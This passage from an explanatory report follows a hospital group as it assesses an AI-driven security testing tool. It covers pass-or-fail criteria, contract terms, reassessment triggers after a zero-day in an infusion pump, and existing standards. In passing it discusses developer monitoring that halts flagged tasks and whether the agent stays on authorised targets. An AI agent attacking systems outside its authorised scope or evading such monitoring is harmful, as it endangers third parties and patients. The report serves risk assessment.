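Six weeks later the vendor returns with a written disclosure process, an outside firm to check and send the reports, and a new confidentiality clause. The process is too new to have a track record, so the group labels this answer partly verified. The group approves the code scanner for a year, but approves live testing only for a 90-day pilot on isolated copies. After the pilot, the head of security may add working systems one at a time. Devices connected to patients stay out of scope.

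### Why a good average is not enough

Suppose the group had instead scored the vendor's first offer and a rival's out of 100 on four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Vendor | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates and data protection | 30% | 100 | 70 |
| Test results | 30% | 90 | 75 |
| Scope and account controls | 20% | 80 | 75 |
| Disclosure of the flaws it finds | 20% | 0 | 70 |
| Weighted total | | 73 | 72.5 |

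The vendor scores highest and would clear a pass mark of 70, even though nobody could report the flaws its tool finds. The 30 points for its excellent certificates and data protection more than make up for its zero for disclosure. But those certificates do not protect a patient in another hospital whose pump has an unreported flaw.

The group could give disclosure more weight, but this approach works for only a few criteria. With a pass mark of 70, an otherwise perfect vendor that scores zero on one criterion fails only if that criterion carries more than 30 per cent of the total. At most three criteria can carry that much, and the hospitals have eleven questions on which a bad answer alone stops the purchase. A pass mark of 95 would catch more of these failures, but would also reject a vendor that scored 90 on everything.

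A question should be pass-or-fail when a bad answer could lead to serious harm that the product's other strengths would not reduce. Average scores suit qualities that a buyer can reasonably trade against each other, such as price, speed and the number of false alarms. The group can apply the pass-or-fail questions first, then score the remaining vendors.

TechRadar's contributor also proposes five pass-or-fail tests, framed as "connect or no-connect" decisions. They cover routes into the model's environment, data, the tool's power to act, containment and accountability. None covers who will report flaws to the software's maintainer, so the vendor's first offer could have passed all five.

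A vendor can satisfy a pass-or-fail question about disclosure by quickly writing a policy that it never follows, so the group asks for past reports and the names of the maintainers who received them.

### Contract terms

RockCyber advises buyers to put each condition of approval in the contract rather than in an email. The hospital group's contract requires the vendor to:

- give 30 days' notice before it changes the model, its version, the harness or a safeguard
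- tell the group the same day if OpenAI limits or withdraws its approval
- report a stolen account, an attack outside the authorised scope or a failed safeguard within 24 hours, and any exposed findings within four hours
- use findings only for repair, and delete each exploit once the group confirms the patch
- return all findings and delete its own copies before any sale of the company
- let the group tell affected maintainers, authorities and other hospitals about a flaw
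- permit an outside test every year and after any major change
- carry insurance for damage to other people's systems
- refund unused fees if the tool is unavailable for more than 30 days

The vendor may install urgent security fixes without waiting out the notice period if it tells the group the same day. The group can pause live tests until it has checked the change.

These terms give the vendor a reason to keep its promises, but a small vendor may be unable to pay for the damage if it breaks them. A refund would also not help a payroll company whose server the tool had attacked. The group therefore keeps its firewall rules and isolated copies even where the contract makes the vendor responsible.

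### What would reopen the assessment

If the vendor replaces GPT-5.6 Cyber with the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to save money, someone has to test the product against a published threshold, and the pilot has to start again. The approval steps and the limits on targets also become more important, because the hospitals cannot count on GLM-5.3 to refuse harmful requests.

OpenAI no longer approves or monitors users, so the group has to reassess how the vendor vets its customers and who reviews the logs. The disclosure process and incident deadlines can stand if the same people remain responsible for them. The assessment of stored findings can also stand if the database has not changed.

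A reclassification is different because the product itself may not change. If OpenAI moved GPT-5.6 Cyber from High to Critical in May 2027, the group should ask why. If new tests had revealed more ability, the hospitals would have underestimated what a thief or a dishonest employee could do with the tool, and they should retest it and reduce the number of accounts. If OpenAI had only reworded its threshold, the danger would be the same as before.

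In either case OpenAI might narrow the vendor's approval or add monitoring that stops flagged tasks partway through. The group would need to check for both changes before its next live test. It could keep using the code scanner in the meantime, and it would not need to reassess how the vendor stores findings.

The third change comes during the pilot, when the tool examines a spare infusion pump and finds a zero-day that would let anyone on the hospital network change a patient's dose. The model, its approval and the login system have not changed, so the group keeps its earlier answers about them. The group first protects patients by moving the pumps to a separate part of the network, without interrupting those in use. It checks the logs to confirm that the tool never reached a working pump, and reports the flaw to the maker the same day.

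The group then has to reconsider who may read the finding. A leak could kill someone, so the group limits the full report to a few named people at the hospitals, the vendor and the maker. It should also review the disclosure deadline, because staff may have to update thousands of pumps by hand and a 30-day limit could expire before they finish. Other hospitals need protection in the meantime, so the maker or a national coordinator can tell them privately to isolate the pumps, without explaining how the attack works.

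The maker's legal duties may also differ from those for ordinary software. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act excludes devices covered by the EU's medical-device regulations, so the group's lawyers should check those regulations instead.

A new checkpoint or harness, a change of owner, a breach at the vendor or a new kind of target should also reopen part of the assessment. RockCyber's quarterly review is a useful backstop, but if a vendor changed models the day after a review, the product could run unassessed for three months. The contract's notice period is meant to prevent this.

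### What existing instruments cover

*Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), which buyers often call SP 800-161, sets out guidance on supplier risk for the US standards institute NIST. Its sample questionnaire covers much of what the hospitals need from any supplier. The questions include whether the product has full administrative access to networks, how hard it would be to switch supplier, whether the supplier guards against dishonest staff, and how it tells customers about incidents. NIST has offered a fillable version since December 2025.

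None of its questions mentions AI. They cover how a manufacturer repairs flaws in its own product, but not what happens to flaws the product finds elsewhere. They also omit declared capability levels, a model developer's approval and authorised targets. The sample impact ratings measure damage to the buyer's own operations, so a leaked flaw that endangered only other hospitals might receive a low rating.

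Boyens and colleagues partly avoid the problem with averages. They rate each weakness separately, and in their example a critical impact produces at least a High risk, however unlikely the event. But they also want supplier risk to be "a weighted factor in award decisions", which could let a low price outweigh it. They recommend that suppliers pass security requirements down to their subcontractors, which is hard to apply here because a vendor with 30 employees can't dictate terms to OpenAI. The vendor can, however, show the hospitals the terms it has accepted.

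The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a controls framework made for AI. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes its 247 control objectives and 320-question questionnaire. Thirteen of the controls concern the model itself, including controls to protect its weights and guard against unauthorised access and prompt injection. The framework also has separate guidance for model providers, application providers and customers, which suits a product whose vendor and model developer are different companies.

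Bregkou lists AI that quickly finds and exploits flaws among the threats to organisations, but her description of the Matrix doesn't mention capability thresholds, limits on whom a tool may attack, or a duty to report what it finds. The hospitals should check the full control list for all three before relying on it.

Her comparison with other standards also shows that a certificate's name can be a poor guide to what it covers. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, has no counterpart to 104 of the Matrix's 247 controls. It deliberately leaves 97 of these, such as physical security and business continuity, to general security standards. A vendor with only an AIUC-1 certificate may therefore have no outside check on those 97 controls.

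Financial regulators' guidance does not bind a hospital, but some of it deals directly with models of this kind. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury issued a joint statement on 15 May 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). In the text published by the FCA, they judge that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve. They tell firms to manage cyber risks from suppliers and open-source software, and to prepare to fix large numbers of flaws found by third parties. They also suggest AI-enabled defences but give no criteria for choosing them. The statement sets no new expectations.

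Australia's regulators come closer to the hospitals' method. APRA, which supervises banks and insurers, names Anthropic's Mythos in a letter on AI and expects boards to monitor dependence on third parties, with defined triggers for action. Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) reports that the markets regulator, ASIC, wants firms to support their governance with evidence such as test results and independent validation, not just assurances. A questionnaire with no evidence attached would not meet that standard.

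OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced revised guidance from three US banking agencies in April. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman noted that the Fed's version does not yet cover generative or agentic AI, and the agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI. Tyche Consulting advises that the June 2023 guidance on third parties still governs models a bank uses through a vendor. A US bank buying the hospitals' tool would therefore start from general supplier rules and have to add its own questions about attacks and disclosure.

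### Unverified promises and weak bargaining power

A careless vendor can still fill in a questionnaire perfectly. The hospitals can reduce this problem by testing eight of the twelve answers themselves, at least in part. For example, they can time the vendor's stop procedure instead of relying on its description. But they can't check whether a contractor has read their findings, or whether the vendor has deleted an exploit from its backups.

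An audit can cover some of what remains. The Cloud Security Alliance's certification scheme has two levels. According to Bregkou, the first is a self-assessment and the second requires a third-party audit. A vendor at either level can truthfully say it takes part, so the buyer should ask which level it holds and request any auditor's report.

Outside testing covers the product's behaviour, but few buyers can rely on the organisations that test leading models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) separates tests of a model from checks on a finished system that uses it. The study, which Google supported, deals only with tests of models, but the hospitals need checks on the finished system.

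Testers also create risks. Hurel and colleagues list stolen credentials and access that continues after a test among the dangers, and recommend giving testers only the access they need, for a limited time. For the hospitals' product, a tester needs only an ordinary user account to check whether the agent stays on its targets, but needs the vendor's cooperation to check who can open the findings database.

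The cost of an outside test is harder for a small buyer to manage. Suppose the tool costs $90,000 a year and the test costs $80,000. A hospital group paying for the test alone would nearly double its first-year bill, while ten groups sharing it would pay $8,000 each. The groups should choose the tester and receive the full report themselves. Each group would still need to test its own firewall and accounts.

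Singapore's financial sector is trying something similar. In July, MAS and ABS (2026), the country's financial regulator and its banking association, announced a joint taskforce on AI-driven threats. Fintech News Singapore reports that the taskforce will test and validate advanced AI tools. Its members include the country's largest banks, so smaller firms would benefit most if it shared the results more widely.

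Buyers can also combine their demands. The *Vendor Supply Chain Risk Management (SCRM) Template* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives organisations of all sizes a common set of questions, so vendors have less reason to complain that every customer wants a different form. The same approach could work for contract terms, since a vendor that rejects a clause from one hospital group may accept it from ten. It works less well if only a few vendors have approval to use a restricted model, because losing a customer matters less to them.

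A small buyer that can't change the contract can still change how it uses the product. Without anyone's consent, the hospitals could buy only the code scanner, run it on a copy that contains no patient data, and block every outside connection except the one to the vendor. These measures wouldn't stop the vendor from selling findings it already holds. If the vendor insists on keeping the right to sell them, the hospitals should spend the money on human testers instead.
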